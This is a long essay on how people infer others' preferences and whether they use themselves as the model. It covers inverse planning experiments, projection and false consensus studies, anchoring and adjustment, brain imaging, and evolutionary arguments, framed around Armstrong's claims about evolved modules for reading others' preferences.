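The model adds up the person's liking for everything in a bag, uses the softmax rule to calculate how likely each choice is, and applies Bayes' rule to estimate the person's likings from the choice made. It then ranks the cards by the estimated liking for X. Jern and colleagues compared this ranking with the students' average ranking. The correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the students' answers.

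They also tried models that used only part of Bayes' rule. One used the probability of each choice if X were the person's favourite, but left out its probability otherwise. The model's correlations were −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks, so it tended to put the cards in the wrong order. It ranked picking X over A as better evidence than picking X over both A and B, because even someone who loves X is slightly more likely to pick something else when there are more alternatives.

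Another model used only how surprising each choice was, and reached 0.74 for sweets and 0.59 for shocks. It made mistakes when every bag contained X, because picking one particular bag out of four is fairly improbable, but we learn nothing about X from it.

The strongest alternative to inverse planning was a feature-based account from older work in social psychology. In this account, observers infer a preference directly from features of the choice, such as how many sweets the person gave up, without considering how the person chose. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and looked for the combination that best matched the students' rankings. For sweets, inverse planning matched the rankings better than all ten features together, but for shocks, two features were enough to match them better than inverse planning did.

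A model with many adjustable weights can fit quirks in the data, so the researchers also tested the features on cards they had not used to set the weights. The average correlations were 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse planning on the same cards. But in a footnote, they report that a version designed to use fewer features and smaller weights reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, which for shocks is almost as good as inverse planning.

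Individual students also differed more than the averages suggest. In the shock group, a single feature fitted 21 of 39 students better than inverse planning did, though the feature varied between students. In the sweets group, it took at least four features to do this for most students, and even ten were not enough for 13 of 41. Some people may therefore use inverse planning for pleasant things and a rule of thumb for unpleasant ones. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that everyone has much the same module, although ranking 47 cards about electric shocks is an unusual task.

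The model did better than rules of thumb in a case where the rules conflict. In 1974, the psychologist Newtson proposed that a choice is stronger evidence of liking X if the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and if the person gave up more attractions to get it. Suppose Lee picks a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel picks a bag with only X over two other bags of one sweet each. The first rule suggests that Rachel likes X more, but the second suggests Lee does, and Newtson could not say which rule should take priority.

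The inverse planning model favours Rachel. If X is her favourite, she won't prefer either of the other single sweets. Lee might love X just as much and still be tempted by a bag with two fairly good sweets, so his choice depends more on what he thinks of A and the rest. The 20 people Jern and colleagues asked online leaned towards Rachel, as Newtson's participants had. In seven other comparisons, with 20 people each, the answers also leaned the way the model predicted. The experiment was too small to show whether the model also predicted how strongly people leaned.

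### Mazes and food trucks

Most people see others move around more often than they see them choose between labelled bags. In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of dots moving through a maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C. They described the dots as intelligent aliens and asked which destination each one was heading for.

Sometimes a wall stood in the way. If the wall was solid, an alien that went around it could be heading for either A or B. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, an alien that went around was probably heading for A, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. In that case, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

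The best inverse planning model allowed the aliens to change their minds occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings. However, a simple rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. The two differed clearly only in a few animations, such as those where the last step was ambiguous but the earlier detour was not. In most ordinary scenes, an observer who reasons about plans and one who just looks at the direction of movement will give the same answer.

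Knowing where someone is going is also not enough to know what they prefer, since a person may walk to the post office every day without liking it. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) therefore asked observers about both likings and beliefs.

In one study's main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to another parking space, where he finds a Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so observers could not have seen him walk towards it.

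Sixteen participants rated 73 scenes of this kind, and the researchers compared their average ratings with four models:

| Model | Correlation for likings | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing the student's reluctance to walk from the model made it much worse at matching what participants thought he believed. A student who doesn't mind walking might look behind the building for no particular reason, so an observer has to assume that he would rather not walk before concluding from his detour that he expected to find something there.

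The cues model did about as well as inverse planning on beliefs, but the researchers had fitted five weights to get that result, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. Inverse planning's high figure for likings mostly reflects differences between seven types of scene, such as those where the student goes straight to the nearest truck or looks behind the building and comes back. When the 73 scenes are compared within each type, the model's predictions about likings had almost no relation to the participants' ratings. The other details of the scenes made little difference to what people thought the student liked.

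In a second experiment, the researchers told 176 people what the walker liked and asked them to use the walker's path to work out where three food carts were. The inverse planning model's predictions again correlated strongly with people's average answers, at 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the three other models. People can therefore use what they know about someone's wants to learn about the world, as when a tourist follows a local office worker to find a good lunch.

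In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants watched two people choose between slot machines that paid out hidden foods. One person shared the participant's tastes and the other did not. Copying the first would have worked well enough, but copying the second would have won the participant food they disliked. A model in which participants inferred the machines' payouts from the two people's choices and tastes explained the participants' behaviour better than imitation did.

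Some of the better evidence for the first half of the two-stage claim comes from observers who use another person's tastes to choose a slot machine for themselves. To do this, an observer must have some representation of those tastes, apart from her memory of what the person did. Memory might be enough if she only had to predict what the person would do next.

### How observers treat mistakes

In the softmax rule, a mistake is a random slip. With β at +1, the woman in the café example would stop at A about 12 per cent of the time even if she preferred B overall. Jern and colleagues think this randomness also covers reasons the observer can't see, such as a wish for variety.

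The researchers tested whether observers allow for people sometimes choosing something other than what they like best. They asked 30 participants to compare pairs of choices. In one pair, Lee picks a sweet once and Rachel makes the identical choice several times. Participants thought Rachel liked the sweet more, although her later choices would add no information if people always picked what they liked best. In all eight comparisons, participants leaned the way the softmax rule predicts, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they like best. A model of perfect choosers predicted a tie every time.

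How much randomness observers expect seems to depend on what they have been told. In the maze study, β measures how rational the participants took the aliens to be. The value that best matched their answers was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, where the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have made the participants expect more erratic aliens, though the task was also harder.

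But real mistakes are often systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents*, point out that people have false beliefs, plan badly, and make choices that are inconsistent over time because of hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward much less if they have to wait even briefly for it, while further delay makes less difference.

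Let's say the woman values the cake at café A at 4 and the soup at café B at 8, and divides each value by 1 plus the number of minutes until she gets it. If she starts 10 minutes from A and 12 minutes from B, the cake is worth 4/11, or about 0.36, and the soup 8/13, or about 0.62, so she sets off for the soup. When she reaches the door of A, the cake is worth 4 and the soup, still 2 minutes away, is worth 8/3, or about 2.7, so she buys the cake.

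An observer who allows only for random slips may treat this as a slip the first time. If it happens every day for a month, a run of slips becomes very improbable, and the observer will conclude that she prefers cake. An observer who knows about temptation can conclude that she prefers soup but keeps giving in to the cake. More observations make the first observer more confident that she prefers cake, but they don't help that observer recognise temptation.

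Evans and colleagues want machines to make the second kind of inference, and they also studied how adults allow for departures from the best choice when interpreting others. People clearly do this in everyday life, as the friends of Armstrong's drunk man did when he missed his train. But the woman's walk doesn't determine whether her real preference is the one she had when she set off or the one at the door, so an observer who treats the earlier one as real is making a normative assumption.

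The experiments also provide less evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour than about how they interpret sensible behaviour. The food-truck study generated 78 scenes but excluded five from its analysis because the walker's behaviour in them was inconsistent with rational agency. In those scenes, participants would have had to decide that the walker was confused, wanted something strange, or was not pursuing anything.

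Baker and colleagues suspect that people attribute too much rationality to each other outside simple settings like walking to lunch. They argue that psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking because they contradict what we expect of ourselves and others. If this is right, observers will sometimes mistake a person's error for a preference. Armstrong relies on the empathy module, E, to tell the two apart, but it may do so less well when someone chooses a pension plan than when someone walks to lunch.

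### One model or two modules

The softmax rule serves as Armstrong's P, since it takes R and gives the probability of each act. Applying Bayes' rule to the softmax rule gives E, so the only thing E adds to P's information is a prior.

The formula that Baker and colleagues give for forecasts in the maze study makes this clear. Written for preferences, it is:

P(next act | past acts) = Σ P(next act | R) × P(R | past acts)

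P computes the first term on the right, and E computes the second by inverting the first. An earlier paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, uses a single model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent will do when its surroundings change. So people may use one model of how others choose, along with some expectations about what others like, both to infer preferences and to predict choices.

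If E and P are one model, they match automatically, which would explain why E's estimates are useful for forecasting. Armstrong's explanation is that E and P evolved together, but a single model would produce the match even in somebody whose model was badly wrong. The observer who assumed that β was +1 thinks the woman prefers café B, and gives a probability of 0.88 that she will go there tomorrow. The observer who assumed that β was −1 thinks she probably prefers A, but gives a probability of 0.90 that she will go to B. Both use the same formula, and both will feel that they understand her if she goes to B again.

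The explanation accounts for the fit between estimates and forecasts, but does not explain why people have a reasonably good model of how others choose. That model might come from natural selection, or people might learn it as children.

Armstrong's clickbait programmer uses P to predict that readers will click on an article and E to judge that they don't want it. A single model can produce both judgements if it includes temptation, so the example doesn't rule out a shared module. Such a model predicts that people will often click on clickbait they don't want. An observer using it to infer preferences would therefore treat a click as only weak evidence that the reader wants the article.

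A single model of how people decide can predict how long they take as well as what they do, and observers can work back from both. The woman might stop outside café A for half a minute before walking on. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) note that a choice shows which option somebody prefers but little about how strongly, whereas a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests hesitation. As their title says, people can learn something about others' preferences from speed even without seeing the choice. An observer with a model of how people decide would not need a further module to do this.

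A practical objection to the one-model view is that working backwards is much harder than working forwards, because the observer has to consider many possible combinations of wants and beliefs and calculate what each would lead to. A person watching a street fight doesn't have time for that. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues suggest that people might speed up routine cases with something like a trained neural network, which would go directly from what they see to an approximate answer. The brain would then have a separate device for E, though that device would have learned its answers from the model that P uses. An injury might damage either the device or the model and spare the other.

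The experiments can't exclude this, because the models describe what observers infer, not how they infer it. A more direct test would change what observers think about how somebody chooses. We could tell them, for example, that the woman has never been to this part of town and doesn't know where anything is. If observers use one model for both tasks, this should change their estimate of what she likes and their forecast of where she will go next by consistent amounts, whereas with two modules one could change without the other.

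### What a good fit leaves open

These experiments usually can't show whether people infer preferences accurately, because the person being judged was imaginary. Rachel and her opinion of sweet X were made up, and the hungry student was a triangle on a screen. A correlation of 0.98 means that the model ranks cards as the students do on average. If the students shared a bias, a model with the same bias would fit their answers better than an accurate model would.

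It is also somewhat unclear which choice rule observers assume. Jern and colleagues replaced the softmax rule with two other common rules. One matched the students' judgments about as well as softmax did, with correlations of 0.97 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The other, in which the probability of picking something rises in proportion to its utility, reached 0.96 for sweets but only 0.71 for shocks. Under all three rules, people are more likely to pick what they like more. The students evidently assumed this too, but the data on sweets hardly distinguish between the rules.

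The scenes are also simple. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes inverse planning as a close match to how observers infer beliefs and preferences, but adds that predicting social emotions requires richer models than interpreting actions usually does. The man with the red face may want to hurt someone because he feels humiliated, which can't be measured in minutes of walking.

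The fits also don't show that the ability is innate. Baker and colleagues tested only adults, and they say that the food-truck model is not an account of what infants are born with. They think that people's understanding of others may change a good deal with experience. An adult who had learned over thirty years that people rarely walk further than they need to would interpret the student's detour the same way as one born expecting it.

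It is also unclear whether observers use themselves as the model for other people. In the maze study, Baker and colleagues propose that people could interpret others' acts by running the machinery they use to plan their own acts in reverse. This would be a form of simulation, and it would support Armstrong's idea that people reuse machinery. But the study's formulas include a planner without specifying whether it is the observer's own, so they would fit equally well if observers relied on general knowledge of how people behave.

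An observer's own tastes could most easily enter through the prior, P(R). Somebody who loves liquorice might expect others to love it too, and then need less evidence to conclude that they do. Jern and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work. Their experiment could not have detected it, because the cards showed the sweets as coloured rectangles, which gave the students no flavours to like or dislike.

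## Guessing from one's own likes: whether people use themselves as the model

Maya loves liquorice, so she buys some for a friend who can't stand it. This mistake is easy to make when people use their own preferences as evidence of someone else's, which psychologists call projection.

If people assess others with the machinery they use to assess themselves, as the reuse claim says, we should expect mistakes like Maya's. Armstrong cites no experiment for this claim, but in *Humans interpreting humans* he warns researchers that they project their own assessments of human rationality onto an agent when they choose the scenarios and adjust a formal model until its agent seems human enough. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as they make it clear.

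### What simulation and theory predict about errors

From the 1980s, the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people understand each other largely by simulation, as Maya would if she imagined opening the present herself and noticed whether she was pleased. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended theory-based inference instead. They compared children to scientists, who form general ideas about what beliefs and desires do and revise them when their predictions fail.

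The two views seem to predict different errors. A simulator has to replace her own preferences with the other person's. Where she doesn't know that they differ, she will use her own, so her errors should lean towards what she likes. A theorist's errors should depend on what is wrong with her theory. If she believes that all children love liquorice, she will buy it for her nephew even if she hates it.

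But a theorist could also err towards her own preferences, because her own likes are among the facts she knows best and she can base her theory on them. Loving liquorice gives her some reason to think that people in general love it. Maya's mistake might not even come from how she understands people, since the liquorice may just have caught her eye in the shop because she likes it. So although simulation predicts errors that lean towards one's own preferences, such errors don't show that anybody is simulating.

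Stronger evidence would be a mistake that people make about themselves and then repeat about others. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) report two experiments on how people judge someone in a different emotional situation from their own. They conclude that people first predict what they themselves would prefer and do in that situation, then adjust for how the other person seems to differ. According to the paper's subtitle, people underestimate how much the fear of embarrassment affects others.

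Suppose a man thinks he would dance on a stage for £5, when he would actually refuse. If he uses himself as the model for the woman sitting next to him, he will expect her to dance too. This pattern would support the reuse claim but not necessarily simulation, since he might be applying one general belief about embarrassment to both of them.

### Learning a stranger's favourite snacks

Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, tested whether people start from their own preferences when they learn somebody else's. They asked 31 people to come to the laboratory hungry and bid up to £3 for each of 40 snacks. The participants then chose one snack from each of 20 pairs.

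Next, the researchers asked them to learn which snack an earlier participant, their "partner", had picked from each pair. After every answer, a yellow box marked the partner's supposed choice, but it was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Each pair came up 30 times, and participants earned a penny for each correct answer.

Participants did worse on pairs where the partner's taste differed from their own. The researchers measured agreement by how much more a participant had bid for the snack the partner picked than for the alternative. Each one-unit increase in this difference multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.75. Participants also answered faster when the answer matched their own preference. Both effects persisted in the last ten rounds of each pair, after participants had stopped improving.

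The effects lasted surprisingly long. Suppose Maya prefers a Bounty bar to sweetcorn and is initially 70 per cent sure that her partner does too, but he picked the sweetcorn. By Bayes' rule, one box marking the sweetcorn reduces her confidence in the Bounty to 37 per cent, and a second reduces it to 13 per cent. After ten rounds, the box will typically have marked the sweetcorn eight times and the Bounty twice, and her confidence in the Bounty will be below 0.1 per cent, nearly the same as if she had started with no opinion. If she still makes more mistakes on this pair than on others, her initial guess can't be the reason.

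Tarantola and colleagues therefore looked for a second way preferences might influence the answers. They used a drift diffusion model, which represents a decision as a point moving between two boundaries, one for each answer. Evidence pushes the point steadily towards one boundary while random noise shifts it back and forth, and the person answers when the point reaches either boundary. Stronger evidence makes answers faster and more accurate.

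Maya's preference could enter this model through her prior:

P(partner picked A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δv))

Here Δv is how much more she bid for snack A than for snack B, and β is how strongly her bids influence her guess about her partner. If β is 0, she starts at 50 per cent whichever snack she prefers. If β × Δv is 0.85, she starts at 70 per cent, as in the example.

Maya's preference could also affect where the point starts. If it starts closer to the Bounty boundary, noise will carry it there more often, even when she knows that her partner picked the sweetcorn. Boxes don't correct this bias, because it doesn't depend on what she believes about her partner.

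The researchers compared models in which people's own preferences influenced the prior, the starting point, both or neither. The model with both influences best predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Its lead over the next best model, in which preferences influenced only the starting point, was more than four times the standard error. So people seem to use their own likes as a first guess about somebody else's, and to give up that guess as evidence comes in. But they also keep a slight bias towards their own favourites, which has little to do with what they think the other person wants.

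### The same bias with nobody to simulate

A second group of 30 people did the same task, but the researchers told them that they were learning a random set of snacks, one from each pair, and did not mention that another person had picked the snacks. These participants had nobody to simulate and no reason to expect the correct snacks to be ones they liked.

They still leaned towards their own favourites. Each extra unit of difference between bids multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 1.55, compared with 1.75 in the first group. They too answered faster when the answer matched their preference, and the model with both influences again made the best predictions.

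This is a serious problem for treating egocentric errors as evidence of simulation. Tarantola and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from a general habit of approaching whatever has been rewarding before. An animal that has often heard a certain birdsong near berries will approach the song, even though it was never rewarded for doing so. In the same way, Maya may lean towards the Bounty simply because she likes Bounties. I think some participants may also have confused their own earlier choices with the answers they were meant to learn, since they had chosen between the same pairs shortly beforehand. This could have happened in both groups.

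On the first round of each pair, before any box had appeared, people who knew they were guessing another person's choice did better than the others and took longer to answer. They seem to have used what they knew about which snacks are popular. Ninety per cent of participants bid more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, a kind of boiled sweet. Someone who prefers Polo Fruits, but realises that this is unusual, should guess that her partner picked the Twix. Adding popularity to the prior clearly improved the model's predictions for the group who knew they were guessing another person's choice, but not for the other group.

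Using popularity in this way is theory-based inference, because participants applied general knowledge about people, sometimes against their own taste. They did so on top of a bias towards what they liked. The experiment doesn't rule out an additional, specifically social form of projection. On the first round, the effect of participants' own preferences differed between the groups by an estimated 0.17, with a standard error of 0.23. This is compatible with no difference or with one about as large as the effect itself.

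The task also required less understanding than most everyday cases, such as working out why someone walked around a building or whether he regretted it. Participants were learning 20 separate answers and could have memorised them without learning what the partner was like.

### When projection is reasonable

Maya may also overestimate how many people share her love of liquorice. Ross, Greene and House demonstrated this effect in four studies in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). People thought their own responses were relatively common, and that responses unlike their own revealed more about a person's character. For example, a man who enjoys karaoke may think that someone who refuses to sing must be unusually shy.

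The effect can be large. Pelham describes a sample of college students in which 30 per cent believed that aliens with technology exist somewhere in the universe. Those believers thought that about 60 per cent of their peers agreed. According to Pelham, neither teaching people about the effect nor offering them large rewards for accuracy seems to eliminate it.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people do better to take their own preferences into account when estimating other people's, even though the resulting effect is called "false" consensus. Suppose Maya thinks every proportion of people who like liquorice, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. She then tries it and likes it. Counting herself as one observation, Bayes' rule gives 2/3 as her best estimate of the proportion who like it. Her brother, starting from the same assumption, tries it and dislikes it, so his best estimate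 is 1/3. They show a false consensus effect of 33 percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly.

The difference between Maya's and her brother's estimates should shrink as they learn about other people. If they both hear that 10 people out of 20 like liquorice, her estimate should be 12/23, or 52 per cent, and his should be 11/23, or 48 per cent. But people don't seem to discount their own preferences this quickly. Tarantola and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which egocentric influences persisted despite contrary evidence. People's mistake may therefore be counting themselves as more than one person's worth of evidence.

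Krueger and Clement (1994) explain that projection tends to help because most people hold popular attitudes more often than unpopular ones, so a person's own attitudes are usually a guide to what others think. In the snack experiment, on average, about 70 per cent of participants preferred the same snack in a pair. With that split, somebody who guesses that a stranger shares her preference will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random. Somebody who knows which snack is more popular and always guesses that one will be right 70 per cent of the time.

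Estimating how much a stranger likes something is harder than guessing which of two things he prefers. Suppose we measure two people's liking for many foods on a scale where each person's average is 0 and standard deviation is 1, and their likings correlate at r. If Maya multiplies her own liking by a weight, w, and uses the result as her guess, her mean squared error will be:

1 − 2wr + w²

If she projects fully, w is 1 and the error is 2(1 − r). If she always guesses the average, w is 0 and the error is 1. The error is smallest, at 1 − r², when w equals r.

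| How Maya guesses | Error | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 2(1 − r) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Always the average | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weighting | 1 − r² | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Full projection is more accurate than guessing the average only if r is above 0.5. If r is 0.3, Maya would do better to ignore her own taste than to assume that the stranger shares it completely, but she would do best to give it a little weight. If her liking for liquorice is 2 standard deviations above her average, she should guess that the stranger's is 0.6 standard deviations above his average.

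The correlation of 0.48 that Tarantola and colleagues report does not belong in this table because it relates a participant's preference to the share of other participants who had the same preference, and a group is easier to predict than one stranger. If any two people's tastes correlate at r, one person's taste correlates with the average of a large group at √r. A correlation of 0.48 with the group would then mean a correlation of about 0.23 between two people.

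The researchers also simulated each participant learning every other participant's preferences. A learner with the observed biases was 0.69 percentage points more accurate than one with none. A biased prior helped mostly early on. The best one gave a 7.2-point advantage in the first round, which virtually disappeared once learning had levelled off. When the researchers replaced the partners' preferences with random ones, learners who relied on their own preferences did worse than neutral learners.

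Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, examined the standard assumption that people predict others badly because they rely too much on their own attitudes. Krueger and Clement cite him for the point that people who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to judge correctly which attitudes are common and which are rare.

Projecting less helps only if people have a better basis for their predictions. Niimi and Watanabe (2014), in *Do we know others' visual liking?*, asked participants in three experiments how much they liked the look of various objects, such as cars and chairs, and what average rating they thought other participants would give. The predictions were no more closely related to the actual averages than the participants' own ratings were, so trying to allow for other tastes had not helped. The predictions were also closer to the predictor's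 own taste than to anybody else's.

### Other reasons for overestimating agreement

The false consensus effect has several explanations that don't involve simulation. One is that people who choose differently have often understood the options differently. If someone asks whether most people prefer dogs or cats, Maya may picture a spaniel while her brother pictures a snarling guard dog, so each gives a sensible answer to a different question. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports larger effects for general questions, which leave more room for interpretation, than for specific ones.

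*Support Models of Social Projection* (2016) attributes the effect partly to the evidence people think of. A tea drinker can easily think of reasons to like tea, but she gives too little weight to the alternatives when the question groups them as "another drink". If the question lists coffee, juice and water separately, she has to consider each one. The researchers found that people projected substantially less when the question listed the less-liked options separately. If people predicted a stranger's choice by running their own decision processes, it is not obvious why the wording of the list would matter.

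People may also want others to agree with them. Welborn and Lieberman (2018) suggest that discounting those who disagree lets people keep believing they are in the majority and avoid the discomfort of being in a minority.

People can project their own preferences onto someone even when they know what that person chose. Orhun and Urminsky, in *Conditional Projection*, describe a woman who knows that a colleague supports John McCain for president over Barack Obama. But she doesn't know whether he loathes Obama or rather likes him, and she could easily guess from her own opinion of Obama.

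### Starting from oneself and adjusting

In a more detailed version of the simulation view, called anchoring and adjustment, people start with their own answer and move away from it step by step, usually stopping too soon. *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment* (2004) tested this on judgements of how other people would perceive things. Participants took longer to answer that someone's perception would differ from theirs than that it would be similar. Their egocentric bias grew when they had to hurry and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate.

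Tamir and Mitchell applied the idea to attitudes in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013). In three studies, participants reported their own attitudes and judged those of a similar or dissimilar person. They took longer to answer for the other person the more that answer differed from their own, as one would expect if they started from their own answer and adjusted it.

Later studies mostly found the same relationship between distance and time, but their results differ on when it occurs. Tamir and Mitchell had taken it as a sign that people project onto those who resemble them. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* retested this claim. Its first two studies supported the claim, but in the third the relationship also appeared for people whom participants saw as dissimilar. The researchers suggest that people may project mainly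 when they know little about someone. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) ran eight experiments on judgments about people whom participants knew, reported in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others varying in similarity and familiarity*. They conclude that people start from themselves and adjust when judging people they know, too.

There is a simpler explanation of the response times. Hutcherson (2019), in *Applying the DDM*, points out that people are inconsistent even when they choose for themselves, particularly about things they neither like nor dislike much, and that these choices also take the longest.

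Suppose Maya says yes or no to 200 foods, once for herself and once for a friend, and decides the same way both times. She has clear opinions about 100 of them, so she gives her usual answer 95 per cent of the time and takes 1 second on each. She has no clear opinion about the other 100, so she answers at random and takes 2 seconds on each. Her two answers will differ for about 10 of the clear foods and 50 of the unclear ones. On average, she will take about 1.8 seconds on the foods where her answers differ and 1.4 seconds on the rest. She can therefore appear to need extra time to adjust to her friend's taste even though she makes no adjustment.

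Hutcherson, Alison Harris and John Clithero found the usual pattern of response times in choices about food. They then compared two models. In the first, people start from their own values and shift to the other person's. In the second, they use the other person's values from the beginning. The second model, which is simpler, generally did better for most participants.

This argument casts more doubt on the adjustment than on the anchor. In the example, Maya judges her friend's taste entirely by her own, which is an extreme form of projection. The argument could also explain why the pattern was clearer for similar people. When Maya judges someone very different from her, many of their disagreements will be about foods she has firm opinions about, so she won't be slow to answer.

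General research on anchoring has also weakened the case for adjustment. After people consider an arbitrary number, their estimates tend to move towards it, and one explanation is that they start from the number and stop adjusting too early. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the number. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no effect of time in four studies with 898 people. These studies used arbitrary numbers as anchors rather than participants' own attitudes, so the results don't directly contradict the 2004 finding that people are more egocentric when they hurry, but they make it less clear what that finding means.

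If people do start from an anchor, it could be someone other than themselves. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others* starts from the idea that we might anchor on someone close to us if that person resembles a stranger more than we do, though the full title adds that anchoring on the self is easier. For example, when Maya buys a present for her sister's colleague, she might ask what her sister would want. If she can do this routinely, her own preferences may be special mainly because she knows them so well. The reuse claim is stronger, because it requires Maya to assess the colleague with the same process she uses to assess herself.

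### What brain scans can show

Brain studies offer another way to test whether people use one process to judge their own preferences and other people's. Tamir and Mitchell (2010), in *Neural correlates of anchoring-and-adjustment during mentalizing*, start from evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead, contributes both to understanding others and to examining one's own mind. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences* reports no regions that were more active when participants estimated someone else's preferences than when they reported their own, even at a very lenient statistical threshold. Hutcherson reports that electrical signals of value appeared at about the same time, and with a similar distribution across the scalp, when people chose for others as when they chose for themselves.

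These results fit the reuse claim, but overlapping activity does not prove a shared process. A scanner measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with a very large number of neurons. Two separate groups of neurons in the same block, one for Maya's own tastes and one for her friend's, would look like a single active spot. Even if the same neurons were active, they might be doing something that both tasks require, such as recalling what liquorice tastes like. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* makes a similar point about the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that researchers often associate with theory of mind. Activity there is not specific to thinking about minds, so it does not prove that a person is doing so.

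Other studies do find differences. *The Neural Correlates Underlying Belief Reasoning for Self and for Others* cites a meta-analysis in which the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex was activated more often by judgements about oneself, and the upper part by judgements about others. It also cites work in which people used the lower part when judging others who resembled them. A simulation theorist might say that we use ourselves as the model for people like us, and something else for everyone else.

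The upper part also becomes more active as people judge a stranger's preferences to be further from their own. *Three Ways in Which Midline Regions Contribute to Self-Evaluation* reports that researchers have interpreted this as the brain correcting its starting point. But Hutcherson's objection to the response times may also apply here. If answers that differ from one's own tend to concern things people are unsure about, the extra activity might reflect a harder decision.

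Rodríguez Aramendía, Esposito and Kaplan (2025), in *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, tried to avoid asking participants to compare themselves with others. Twenty people first rated themselves, two fictional individuals and two groups (city people and country people) on how likely each was to do everyday things, such as eating spicy food. Here too, they took longer to give ratings that were further from their ratings of themselves.

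In the scanner, participants worked out whether a stranger's rating was closer to that of one of these groups or to a middle rating of 5. Although they didn't need their own ratings for this, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation, reflected how far the group's rating was from their own. They also made the most mistakes when that distance was moderate. People may therefore compare others with themselves even when they don't need to. However, these participants had rated themselves on the same activities beforehand, which may have encouraged the comparison.

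Mirror neurons once seemed to offer the most direct evidence for simulation. In the 1990s, researchers in Parma discovered cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Goldman and others thought these cells might be a basis for understanding other minds, and popular accounts later attributed much of human empathy to them. Many researchers now think only that the cells may help with recognising movements. Mirroring a person's movement is not enough to know what that person wants. For example, an onlooker whose brain perfectly mirrored Alice's hand movement as she called Bob's bet would still not know whether she wanted to win the money or was attracted to Bob.

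Researchers would have to change a process to find out whether two judgements both depend on it. For example, they could feed Maya so much liquorice that she wants no more that evening, then ask whether a stranger who has eaten none would like some. Her answer should stay the same if she relies on what she knows about people, including her own usual love of liquorice, but she should now expect the stranger to refuse if she relies on her current appetite. The researchers would also have to give her a version of the task without a stranger, because Tarantola's second group leaned towards their favourite snacks without thinking about anyone else.

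## Toddlers, twins and late signers: whether the faculty is evolved or learned

Armstrong turned to evolution because of his theorem. He said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he looked to human evolution for the right assumptions to add to behaviour. This search led to the evolved-origin claim, that natural selection gave everyone much the same E and P.

### Armstrong's evolutionary story

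The evolutionary story begins with animals that have instincts but no preferences. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land, and artificial lighting now draws them the wrong way. Natural selection can improve an instinct only once per generation, so it came to favour animals that could plan. These animals needed preferences to choose between plans. Some animals later evolved the ability to model themselves and other members of their species, perhaps because they had started lying to each other and had to detect lies.

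Armstrong says the story isn't accurate, so it can't count as evidence, and the hypothesis depends more on his remark that evolution is lazy. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave a more precise argument for a similar conclusion in 1990. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated organ works reliably only if nearly everybody carries all the genes for it. If E needed 20 genes and 90 per cent of people carried each one, only about 12 per cent would have all 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). So if E is complicated and inherited, and nearly everybody has a working one, its genetic basis must be nearly uniform.

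But the argument assumes that E is inherited, and people can also become alike by learning from similar experiences. For example, nearly everyone knows that fire burns, and they could all have learned this from experience.

Armstrong also argues from the mistakes people make when they attribute motives to the wind, the weather and the stock market. He concludes that E can't be pure logic, which any intelligent being would share, and must depend on how humans evolved. The mistakes do suggest that E suits people better than it suits weather. But a girl who had learned about motives entirely from her family might also apply what she learned too widely and think that thunder was angry.

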